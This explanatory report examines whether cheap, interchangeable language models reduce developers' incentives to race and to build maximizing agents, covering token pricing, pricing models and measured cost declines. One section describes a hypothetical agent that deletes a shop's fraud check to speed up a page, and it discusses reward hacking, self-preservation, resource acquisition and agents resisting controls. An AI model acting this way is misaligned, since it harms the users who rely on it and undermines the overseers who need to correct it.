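# Do price wars and interchangeable language models limit the rewards of building the best AI?

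## What is the argument that cheap, interchangeable models ease the pressure for maximizing agents?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, computer code and other output in response to written requests. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones, called frontier models, and many more train models that come close. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen steeply since 2023, and unhappy customers can usually switch suppliers. Some people think this is good for safety, because if the best model earns little more than the second-best, developers have less reason to race one another or to build AI agents that pursue their objectives as far as they can. Others think thin profits make matters worse.

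### How companies sell language models

Sellers price language models by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. They charge separately for the tokens a customer sends in and the tokens the model produces, and quote both prices per million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that output costs more because a model processes a prompt in a single pass but writes one token at a time. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, the intermediate working before an answer, which add to the bill. Sellers offer a deep discount on text they have already processed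 and stored.

Businesses mostly buy tokens through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. A firm can then build a model into its own product and pay for what it uses. Individuals more often subscribe. In June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *How much does it really cost to use Claude Fable*, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Pro in a plan at $200 a month, while developers who used GPT-5.5 through the API paid $5 and $30 per million tokens. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour programming session with its model Opus 5 costs about 70 cents: 25 cents for the 50,000 tokens the model takes in, 37.5 cents for the 15,000 it produces, and 8 cents for running time.

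The company that trains a model does not have to be the one that runs it. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Demirer and colleagues divide the market into creators, who train models; inference providers, who own or rent the computers that run them; and aggregators, who resell access to many models through one interface. The largest aggregator, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models and takes 5.5 percent when a customer buys credit.

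How much this division matters depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The creator of a closed model keeps them and so controls who may run the model and on what terms, while creators of open-weight models, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish them for anyone to download. More than twenty providers run some of these open-weight models, all selling the same product at prices the model's creator doesn't control. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, applies the textbook result that with many competing firms, price should approach the cost of serving one more request.

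### Commodities and prizes

Commoditization happens when rival products become such close substitutes that buyers choose mainly on price, as they do with crude oil. Kannegieter (2025) writes in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* that this could happen to AI models if open models caught up with closed ones, or if competing firms kept matching each other's advances. Either way, no company could keep a lead in performance for long. Kannegieter was writing two months after cheap models from DeepSeek shook stock markets in January 2025, and thought commoditization was a real possibility but had not yet happened.

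In a price war, sellers repeatedly cut prices in response to each other's cuts. Spare capacity encourages this because an idle computer earns nothing. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes model providers with too much capacity selling below the cost of serving a request to win market share, and warns that these prices may not last.

In this argument, the opposite of a commodity business is a winner-take-all market, which the economists Frank and Cook define in *Winner-Take-All Society* as one where a small difference in performance often brings a very large difference in reward. In recorded music, for example, a listener who can hear the best singer in the world has little reason to pay for one who is almost as good. Olympic sport is another example, and Frank and Cook's *How Winner-Take-All Markets Arise* quotes a commercial that ran "You don't win the silver medal, you lose the gold."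 Piece-rate factory work is different, because a worker who assembles 100 widgets in a week earns only about 1 percent less than a colleague who assembles 101.

A related idea is convex returns, where each equal step up in performance pays more than the one before. If the first step adds $10 to a developer's income, the second $20 and the third $80, the developer gains most from the third step. Convex returns depend on the level of performance, whereas rewards in a winner-take-all market depend on rank. Buyers might value a model that can finish a month's work far more than one that can finish a week's, yet pay little for it if five companies offer one.

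There are reasons to expect AI to favour a winner. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, points out that an advanced model, like a television show, costs a lot to make and much less to copy, and that markets for such goods risk ending in monopoly or oligopoly. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds that the early writings of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game.

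### One job done two ways

An AI agent works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose an online shop's checkout page takes six seconds to load, and the owner asks an agent to fix it.

A bounded agent gets a target and some limits, such as making a page load in under two seconds while spending no more than five dollars on tokens and changing only the checkout code. It tries repairs until the page loads in 1.9 seconds, then reports the result and stops. A maximizing agent is scored on load time, and lower is always better, so it keeps going after it reaches 1.9 seconds. It compresses the images and then removes them, rewrites the database, and removes the fraud check because it takes a fifth of a second.

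The first case involves different kinds of limits, and an agent may have one without the others. For instance, an agent with a five-dollar budget and no target would still get as much as it could out of the five dollars.

The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for stopping at good enough. A decision-maker decides how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first one that meets that standard. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, defended this as a way to choose with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information, where finding the best option would be impossible. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to software, and treats an agent's spending limits, decisions to stop and referrals to a human supervisor as examples of satisficing.

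Another way to optimize less hard is to use a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the tenth of available actions that it estimates to be best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely fine, but an agent that optimizes as hard as it can might select the rotten one.

That can happen because the score is rarely exactly what the owner wants. The shopkeeper cared about fraud, but load time didn't measure it. Researchers call exploiting such gaps reward hacking, and most known cases have done little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the harm grows with the agent's ability. In its mathematical model, *r\** represents the designer's true preferences over outcomes. The agent receives only an approximation, *r̂*, and follows the policy with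 the highest expected score on *r̂*, given what it has learned about the world. The paper calls the result catastrophic if its value under *r\** falls below a safety threshold. That threshold is no higher than the best value a policy could achieve without information about the world or the designer's wishes, so a catastrophic result is worse than what an agent that knows nothing could achieve.

Marklund and colleagues show that, under the conditions they set, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make the objective safe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. The danger comes from an agent skilled enough to raise its score on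 outages and simulation tests in ways nobody foresaw. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still yields valuable results, which formalizes the case for bounds.

An agent that pursues almost any goal for a long time also develops subgoals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) singles out self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are useful for most goals and likely to bring an agent into conflict with people. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimization favours resisting controls, because limiting what an agent may do also rules out some high-scoring courses of action. Researchers disagree considerably about how likely any of this is.

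### The argument in four links

Different writers supply the pieces of the hopeful argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Rival models become close substitutes. Customers need not actually move for this to affect prices, since a seller has to reckon with the possibility that they might. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored those of other Chinese suppliers since early 2025, even for customers who never switched.

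2. The return to being best therefore falls. This return is the extra profit a developer earns from having the top model rather than a slightly worse one. When a nearly equal model is available for very little, the leader can charge only for the difference between the two.

3. Developers therefore race less and can afford restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog essay, makes the general case from history: Edison, Benz and Ford grew rich, but they locked nobody out, and every developed country now has electricity and cars. On this view a developer two years behind has slightly worse AI, and can spend time on testing without losing everything. The essay makes an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that whoever crosses some threshold first cannot be caught.

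4. Developers and buyers therefore accept bounded agents. Bounds have a price. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects satisficers and quantilizers to perform significantly worse, and for that reason doubts that they are a cost-effective safeguard. But if the last few points of performance earn a developer almost nothing, giving them up costs almost nothing, and a shopkeeper whose page loads in 1.9 seconds may have no use for them anyway.

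The argument runs from lower prices to lower profits to weaker incentives, but each of these can change without the others. A price may fall because the seller's costs fell, leaving profit unchanged. Profit may also fall without reducing the reward for the next improvement, as in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a blog post that models a single closed developer facing a free open-weight rival. A better free model reduces the developer's earnings, but as long as it remains behind the developer's current model, the extra revenue from a further upgrade does not change. The incentive to upgrade shrinks only once the free model is due to overtake the current one. A leading developer could also lose many of its customers but keep those who pay the most. In the model behind the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, users who place a low value on AI move to cheap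 open models, while those who value it highly stay with premium ones.

### The opposing argument

Opponents can grant the first two links and turn the third around. Restraint costs money. It means safety staff, weeks of testing before a release, and a product that sometimes stops where a rival's would go on. A company with comfortable profits can pay for that, and a company selling at cost may not survive it. A short forum post, *What would be the consequences of commoditizing AI*, gives this as the common view: fierce competition selects for firms that respond to the market and cut corners on safety, while a monopoly has slack to care about such things. (The same post allows that commoditization might also reduce AI research, which is closer to the hopeful side.)

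A seller of near-identical goods also has reason to fear a small shortfall in quality. If two agents cost the same and customers can switch in an afternoon, the seller whose agent stops early may lose the sale. The pressure to maximize remains even though being slightly better earns little profit, because being slightly worse can put a company out of business.

Kannegieter adds that a developer's safety rules bind only the people who use its models. Once similar models are available under other jurisdictions, the teams that write and enforce those rules lose influence, and voluntary agreements become harder to reach with each new producer that has to join. Without those tools, Kannegieter writes, the case for building faster becomes more appealing.

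A separate objection to the fourth link starts from Simon's reason for satisficing. He recommended it to decision-makers who could not calculate everything, and expected the advice to change as computers grew more powerful. He also noted that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful. Cheap tokens make calculation less scarce. At the rates in Anthropic's example, a hundred hours of an agent's work costs about $70, so the shopkeeper might well let it run past two seconds to see what else it finds. Anthropic already advertises Fable 5.2 for work that lasts days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of others or even more than a thousand. After the DeepSeek shock, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicted that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. When tokens were expensive, the bill gave buyers a reason to stop an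 agent once its result was good enough, and each price cut weakens that reason.

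## How much can the best model earn when rivals are nearly as good?

How much a developer can charge for the best model depends on what else its customers could buy. The simplest case, with two sellers, identical buyers and no switching costs, leaves out a lot, but it shows that a developer's profits can collapse while its incentive to improve stays as strong as before.

### Pricing against a close rival

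Suppose a leader and a rival sell answers to the same kind of task, and serving one task costs each of them *c*. The leader's answer is worth *v* to a buyer and the rival's is worth a smaller amount, *w*. The rival will cut its price to win customers, but it won't go below *c*, because it would then lose money on every task. At that price, a buyer who chooses the rival comes out ahead by *w* − *c*. The leader, charging a price *p*, keeps the buyer only if its own offer is at least as good:

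*v* − *p* ≥ *w* − *c*

The highest price that meets this condition is *p* = *c* + (*v* − *w*). The leader's margin on each task is therefore *v* − *w*, the difference in value between the two answers, and the rival sells nothing. Either seller's payoff per task is max(0, own value − other seller's value), the larger of zero and the difference.

Say buyers have one million tasks a month and serving a task costs $1. The leader's answer is worth $10 and the rival's $8. The leader charges $3, keeps $2 of it, and earns $2 million a month. If the rival improves until its answer is worth $9.50, the leader has to cut its price to $1.50 and earns only $0.5 million.

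Now suppose the leader can make its answers worth another 50 cents. Its monthly profit would rise from $2 million to $2.5 million against the $8 rival, and from $0.5 million to $1 million against the $9.50 rival. The gain is $0.5 million in both cases because the rival's value lowers the leader's profit by the same amount before and after the improvement. The rival's progress therefore cuts the leader's profit by three quarters without reducing its reward for improving.

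Two other changes have different effects, which the table sets beside the first.

| Situation | Leader's price | Leader's monthly profit | Gain from another 50 cents of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3.00 | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Serving cost halves for both sellers | $2.50 | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Rival's answer improves to $9.50 | $1.50 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
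| Buyers value nothing beyond a $10 answer | $3.00 | $2 million | nothing |

The last row is the only one in which the reward for improving disappears, although the leader's price and profit don't show this. Buyers already have what they need, so a better answer is worth no more to them. If the rival also reaches $10, both sellers earn nothing and neither can gain by improving.

Demand for better answers would rarely flatten for everyone at once. Suppose better answers matter for only 100,000 of the million tasks and are worth 50 cents more on each. The improvement then brings in $50,000 a month, a tenth of the earlier amount. But if those tasks are hard and valuable enough that a better answer is worth $5 more on each, the gain is again $500,000 a month.

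*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, projects that the cost of training a frontier model will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of reproducing the previous generation falls towards $5 million. Frontier models would become luxury goods, and a minority of buyers, in fields such as new science and high-stakes regulated work, would have to cover their development costs. These projections rest on assumed growth rates, and the scenario depends on those buyers paying enough.

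The rival, whose answer is worth $8, earns nothing, and it would still earn nothing if it improved the answer to $9.50. Once its answer is worth more than $10, each further dollar of value brings in $1 million a month. The winner makes every sale, even when its profit is tiny, so a developer that is behind gains nothing by closing most of the gap. A free or nearly free rival therefore matters a lot, because it can hold down the leader's price without making money itself. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*.

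Sellers may also differ in their cost of serving a task, and a cost advantage adds to the margin just as a quality advantage does. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) designs a purchasing platform on which a user sets a minimum quality and the providers that meet it compete on price. Providers earn nothing extra for quality above the minimum, and the margin of the cheapest qualified provider depends on how far its cost is below that of the next cheapest. That margin varied significantly with the task and the minimum. Users could pay less than under today's fixed prices when qualified providers had similar costs, but more when one provider was much cheaper to run than the rest.

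### How long the lead lasts

The monthly figures don't account for how long the leader stays ahead. A $2 gap earns the leader $24 million if it lasts 12 months, but $8 million if the rival closes it after four.

A shorter lead reduces the reward for improving, though a smaller quality gap does not. An extra 50 cents of quality is worth $6 million over a 12-month lead but only $2 million over a four-month one, because the rival copies the improvement along with everything else when the lead ends. This is the most direct way that close rivals can weaken a developer's incentives.

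Whether the remaining reward is enough depends on the cost of training. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a supplier trains a model when

(price − serving cost) × expected lifetime usage ≥ training cost.

With a $2 margin per task and a million tasks a month, a model that costs $10 million to train pays for itself over a 12-month lead but loses $2 million over a four-month lead. A model that costs $5 million is profitable in both cases, but a developer with four-month leads needs three of them a year to bring in the $24 million that one would earn over a 12-month lead. After training costs, it keeps $9 million instead of $19 million. A shorter lead can therefore leave a developer earning less and having to keep releasing new models to earn anything, until training becomes so expensive that it gives up.

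### Open models and the incentive to race

Jessica Taylor applied this kind of reasoning to open-weight models in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (May 2024), a response to people who said that open models make developers race harder. Taylor assumes that a single closed developer faces a free rival, and that a customer gets *f(x)* of value per day from a model that cost *x* to train. There are *n* identical customers over *m* days, and serving costs are small enough to ignore.

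If the best open model cost *x* to train and the company's own model cost a larger sum *y*, customers will pay up to the difference in value, so the company's revenue is

*nm*(*f(y)* − *f(x)*).

A better open model reduces this. But if the company upgrades to a more expensive model that costs *z*, the upgrade adds *nm*(*f(z)* − *f(y)*), which doesn't depend on *x*, just as the gain in the example above didn't depend on the rival's value.

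An upgrade is worth less to the leader if the open model will later overtake the leader's current model. In the earlier example, the leader has a $10 answer and faces an $8 open model. Upgrading to a $12 answer adds $24 million over a year if the open model never improves, or if it improves to $9.50 after four months. But if the open model improves to $11 after four months, the upgrade adds only $16 million. It brings in an extra $2 million a month for the first four months and $1 million a month afterwards. Taylor concluded that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged, and compared this with intellectual property law, which rests on the idea that people create less when others can give their work away.

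In the $11 case, though, a leader that doesn't upgrade earns nothing after the fourth month. The upgrade is now the only way to stay in business, even though it is worth less than before. A company that maximizes profit would base its decision only on the $16 million, but managers who care about the company's survival might consider that as well.

Some replies to Taylor's post made a similar point. One imagined a developer that is somewhat reluctant to push AI forward. With no open competitor, the developer can hold back because its current models already make money. With an open model close behind, it pushes as hard as it can to stay ahead. Once the open model catches up, the developer goes bankrupt and stops. Another reply noted that a simple penalty for advancing the frontier wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would scale down the revenue from every model, and that the developer's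 preferences must be nonlinear in some way. A strong aversion to bankruptcy would be one such nonlinearity.

In other replies, people questioned whether money is the right thing to count. A developer that wants the prestige of having the best open model has reason to release its next one sooner when a rival's model overtakes its own. Start-up founders tend to believe strongly that they will succeed, so they may keep trying to stay ahead for a long time despite poor prospects. Governments may care more about a decisive lead over other countries than about revenue. A country too far behind to compete might start spending heavily once an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier.

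Taylor also named several things the model omits, including the help that open models give to people training closed ones. The assumption that there is only one closed developer matters most. Taylor admitted that this assumption was flawed but defended it, arguing that two identical closed models would undercut each other until the price was almost zero. Models with different strengths, however, might each have a small monopoly, for instance in programming. The conclusion is most convincing for a company that is well ahead in some line of work and competes there only with free models.

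*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a parallel result for spending on safety. In its economic model, open-weight models change what customers could do if they left their provider. That changes how the gains are split, but not how much anyone invests. This result holds if the open model behaves like the provider's own.

### Buyers who want different qualities

If buyers are identical, the weaker seller gets no customers. Real buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and that can keep a weaker seller in business. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality and set prices, in that order. All buyers agree on which product is better, but richer ones will pay more for it. The model assumes that production costs nothing and that the richest buyer's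 income is between two and four times the poorest buyer's.

If exactly two firms enter, they choose different qualities and both make a profit. Let incomes run evenly from *a* to *b*, and call the two qualities *H* and *L*. When they are fairly close, the firms' revenues are:

- better firm: ((2*b* − *a*)/3)² × (*H* − *L*)/*H*
- weaker firm: ((*b* − 2*a*)/3)² × (*H* − *L*)/*L*

Both contain the quality gap *H* − *L*, so both shrink as the products become more alike. With incomes from 1 to 3 and qualities of 10 and 8, the better firm charges four times as much as the weaker one, serves five sixths of the buyers and earns 20 times the revenue. If the weaker firm raises its quality to 9.5, the better firm's revenue falls by 75 percent and the weaker firm's falls by almost 80 percent. The weaker firm would earn more by keeping its quality at 8 and serving the buyers who want something cheap.

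The formulas also give the reward for improving. If the better firm goes from 10 to 10.5, the revenue it gains is about 19 percent larger against the rival at 9.5 than against the rival at 8. A closer rival slightly raises the reward here, even though it wipes out most of the firm's revenue, whereas in the first example it left the reward unchanged.

In Shaked and Sutton's model, when three or more firms are in the market, they all choose the highest quality available, prices fall to the cost of production, and nobody makes a profit. This is close to the opposite of what the hopeful argument predicts. No firm can do better by offering something worse, because the product with the lowest quality earns nothing. Since entering costs money, firms that foresee this stay out and only two enter, but the result still applies if several have already committed themselves.

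The limit of two products comes from the narrow range of incomes, and more products can survive as that range widens. The range for AI is surely far wider than fourfold, since the customers include both students and banks. So there should be room for several tiers of model, although Shaked and Sutton could not prove that profits survive when there is room for more than two products. They also assume that each firm sells a single product, whereas AI developers sell both cheap and expensive models.

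A year later, Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, found that whether such a limit exists depends on how quality affects the cost of supplying one more customer. If better quality comes mainly from research, the best product may cost little more to supply than a mediocre one, and every buyer would choose it if all products sold at cost. The sellers of the best products can therefore drive down prices until nobody wants the worse ones, and only a few firms can charge more than cost, however large the market grows. If better products cost much more to supply, some buyers will prefer cheaper ones even when everything sells at cost, and any number of firms can stay in the market.

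Language models involve both kinds of cost. Training is a research cost, paid once, but a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning also makes each answer more expensive. Shaked and Sutton allow for a mixed outcome in which a few firms sell distinct, better products above cost and any number of others sell one identical product at cost. This looks rather like today's market, where companies that run the same open-weight model sell access to it at cost.

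### Fixed costs and the number of survivors

Prices that barely cover the cost of serving customers leave nothing to pay for training. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton worked out how such prices affect the number of firms. Sunk costs are those a firm can't recover if it leaves the market, such as the money it spent training a model.

Suppose the developers in a market together earn $24 million a year above their serving costs, and each has to spend $4 million a year on training. Six equal firms can break even. If a price war cuts the total to $12 million, each of the six earns only $2 million and loses $2 million after paying for training. Firms then leave or merge until the rest can cover their costs. If margins stay low, only three will remain, so tougher price competition will have made the market more concentrated.

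Symeonidis (1999), in *Price Competition and Market Structure*, tested this on British manufacturing. In the 1950s, agreements that significantly restricted competition, many of them by fixing prices, covered almost half of the sector. A 1956 law led firms to abandon most of these agreements, which made price competition tougher in the affected industries. Industries that had never had such agreements could serve as a comparison. Between 1958 and 1977, the change raised the market share of the five largest firms by about 6 percentage points in industries where technology largely dictates the fixed costs. The effect was no weaker in industries that spent heavily on research.

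Symeonidis points out that theory gives no clear prediction for research-heavy industries, because firms there can choose how much to spend on research. If AI developers responded to a price war by training smaller models, their fixed costs would fall and more of them might survive, though progress would be slower. If they kept or raised their training budgets, fewer would survive. Firms in these industries also tend to spend more on research as the market grows, so a bigger market doesn't necessarily support more firms.

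Low profits during a price war are a poor guide to what the winners will eventually earn. If a price war reduces six developers to three, the remaining three can expect better margins, and a developer might accept years of losses to be one of them. Developers would then be competing to outlast their rivals rather than to have the best model this month, and the reward may well be larger.

Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A company that has already built a plant may keep running it at an overall loss as long as the price covers its running costs. This happened mostly outside the US Gulf Coast. Lieberman thinks stronger price competition on the Gulf Coast pushed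 out old and inefficient plants faster, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Owners of AI data centres are in a similar position, so a shake-out could take years. But a trained model, unlike a plant, soon falls behind, and its owner has to pay for a new one or stop competing at the frontier.

### Innovating to escape a rival

Many economic models from before 2005 implied that competition discourages innovation because it reduces the profit an innovator can expect. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that the incentive to innovate depends on the difference between profit after an innovation and profit before it.

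Two developers with equally good models might each make a profit of $1 million a month if they avoid undercutting each other. A new model worth $2 more per task would raise one developer's profit to $2 million a month, a gain of $1 million. In a price war, both make no profit, so the same new model would bring a gain of $2 million. The price war therefore doubles the reward for getting ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.

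Tougher price competition speeds up development at firms that are level with each other but slows it at firms that are behind. A trailing developer earns nothing now. If it catches up, it can share in good profits when firms don't compete hard on price, but it would gain little in a price war.

In their model, the research effort of each of two level firms is

*n* = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*.

Here π is the profit of a firm that is one step ahead, and Δ is the share of that profit a level firm gains by pulling ahead. Δ ranges from one half when the two level firms collude fully to 1 when they compete as hard as possible. *h* is the rate at which a trailing firm catches up by copying alone. If π is 0.5 and copying is impossible, moving from full collusion to full competition raises effort from about 0.7 to 1. If *h* then rises to 0.75 under full competition, effort drops to 0.5. Easy copying can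 thus undo all the effort that tougher competition added, much as a shorter lead time can.

Aghion and colleagues assume for simplicity that no firm can be more than one step ahead, since a trailing firm automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances. A leader in this model therefore does no research. Real developers can be further ahead, so the model applies better to close competitors than to a company with a long lead.

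When competition is weak, firms with similar technology have little reason to try to get ahead of each other, so most industries consist of closely matched firms, and more competition increases innovation. Once competition is strong, most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation is therefore highest at some middle level of competition, forming an inverted U. Aghion and colleagues found this shape in the patents of 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It held up when they used privatizations, European trade rules and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused. Innovation peaked where profit margins were around 5 percent, and the curve was steeper in industries whose firms had similar technology.

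Later evidence is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, list studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the inverted U. A study of US data found less innovation where competition was stronger, while one of Spanish data found more. The Spanish study also allowed for bankruptcy, which gives trailing firms a reason to innovate even when catching up would earn them little. Griffith and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative, though Griffith helped propose the inverted U.

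Evidence from the computer chip industry suggests that close rivalry doesn't always speed up innovation. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study of Intel and AMD, which for years were the two main makers of processors for personal computers. The study estimated that competition from AMD slowed innovation but still left consumers better off, because the lower prices were worth more to them than the quality they lost.

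Frontier AI developers with similar models look like the evenly matched firms for which the escape-competition effect, the incentive to innovate to get ahead of close rivals, is strongest. But their rivals also copy quickly, which weakens that incentive. We can't tell from theory whether the close competition or the fast copying matters more.

### What to measure

The economic models differ on how close rivals affect a developer's incentives, but in all of them the effect depends on the same four quantities.

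How much the best model can earn depends partly on how much more customers will pay for it than for its rivals, after allowing for any difference in serving costs. This is a better measure of its lead than its score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models), because customers may not care at all about a five-point lead.

A model's lead time should run from its release until a rival offers one that buyers treat as equivalent, which may happen after the rival matches it on a test. Open-weight models tend to follow the best closed ones by months, and in the example above, a $10 million model was worth training with a 12-month lead but not with a four-month lead.

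How much buyers would pay for higher quality is harder to observe, because it concerns models that don't exist yet. The best evidence comes from releases of better, more expensive models. If buyers switch to the new model, developers are still rewarded for improving, whatever has happened to the price of older models. If most buyers stay with older models, the reward depends largely on how many switch and how much they spend.

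The last is the number of survivors, which should count only companies that still pay to train frontier models, not those that just run other companies' models. A common index of market concentration adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to a change from about two equal sellers to about five. The shake-out we would expect from Sutton's theory had not appeared in that index.

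## How fast have prices fallen, and for which models?

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from about 40 percent a year to 900-fold a year. They differ mostly because they measure different prices over different periods. Sellers' list prices for their best models have followed no steady trend.

### Four kinds of price

The list price is what a seller posts for a million tokens. The quality-adjusted price is what it costs to get a fixed level of performance, whichever model supplies it. The average price paid is total spending divided by the number of tokens bought, so it depends on which models customers choose. The cost per finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it succeeds:

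cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a developer sells one model in January for $10 per million tokens. It scores 50 on a test and uses 1,000 tokens per task. In July the developer releases a better model, also at $10, which scores 70 but reasons for longer and uses 3,000 tokens per task. It also releases a small model at $1 that matches the old score of 50. All the customers move to the better model. If we ignore failed attempts, the four measures come out like this:

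| Measure | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the best model, per million tokens | $10 | $10 |
| Price of a score of 50, per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Average price paid, per million tokens | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of a task on the best model | 1 cent | 3 cents |

Someone could truthfully report that prices fell by 90 percent, stayed the same or tripled.

Real sellers behave much like this one. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models keep their launch price while on sale. On OpenRouter, the price of a closed model changed in only 1.8 percent of weeks, compared with 5.5 percent for open-weight models. Sellers also tend to release new versions at the old price. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An index that tracks each model's own price will therefore miss most of the improvement in what buyers get for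 their money.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The research group Epoch AI used scores on six benchmarks to measure how quickly the price of matching an older model had fallen. One of its milestones was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, counting input and output together. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat its score for $0.12 per million. A trend line through the models in between shows the price falling 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

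The 900-fold figure deserves little weight. It appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. Only four models define that trend, and extrapolating a roughly 60-fold fall over seven months to a full year gives a figure in the hundreds. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

A price per token also misses the fact that newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced the whole test. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated

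log(cost of the test) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time

where logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the rate at which the cost changes for an unchanged score. The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since those are the ones a careful buyer would consider.

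The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics, which the paper summarizes as 5- to 10-fold. The 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond is wide, from 2.4 to 11.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but this is based on 13 data points and is too uncertain to rule out a rise in costs. When the sample includes every model, the estimate for GPQA Diamond drops to 3.8-fold a year.

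Epoch AI revisited the question with more data in 2026. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) put the decline at six times the pace for computing power and four times the pace for DNA sequencing. In its leading example, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004, a fall of about 725-fold according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026). That is more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the 13-fold average across the five benchmarks.

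CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports an even larger drop. It used measurements of cost per task from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and found that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year before.

These methods all follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. They are good for estimating how much a well-informed buyer with a fixed need could save by shopping around. But few buyers shop around every month, and a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a science quiz may still do worse at the buyer's work.

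### What buyers paid

Demirer and colleagues tracked the lowest price at each level of a composite intelligence score. For models comparable to GPT-4, the best model of 2023, that price fell about a thousandfold in two years. They kept that figure in the version of their paper published in 2026.

Yet the average price paid hardly moved during 2025. Buyers paid about $1 per million input tokens all year, while the price of output tokens fluctuated between about $2 and $4 per million. The intelligence score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the same months. Firms were upgrading to better models as prices fell, according to a passage from the published version quoted in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

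How far this holds outside the study depends on its data, most of which Demirer and colleagues collected from OpenRouter's website and archived copies of it. The price data start in July 2023, with gaps until November 2024, and the analysis of usage starts in January 2025. OpenRouter lists nearly every model that firms can buy through an API, which makes it unusually good for comparing suppliers. But its customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens. Developers who chose a service with hundreds of models probably switch to new models sooner than most. That would keep the average price up, because they would spend their savings on better models sooner than other firms.

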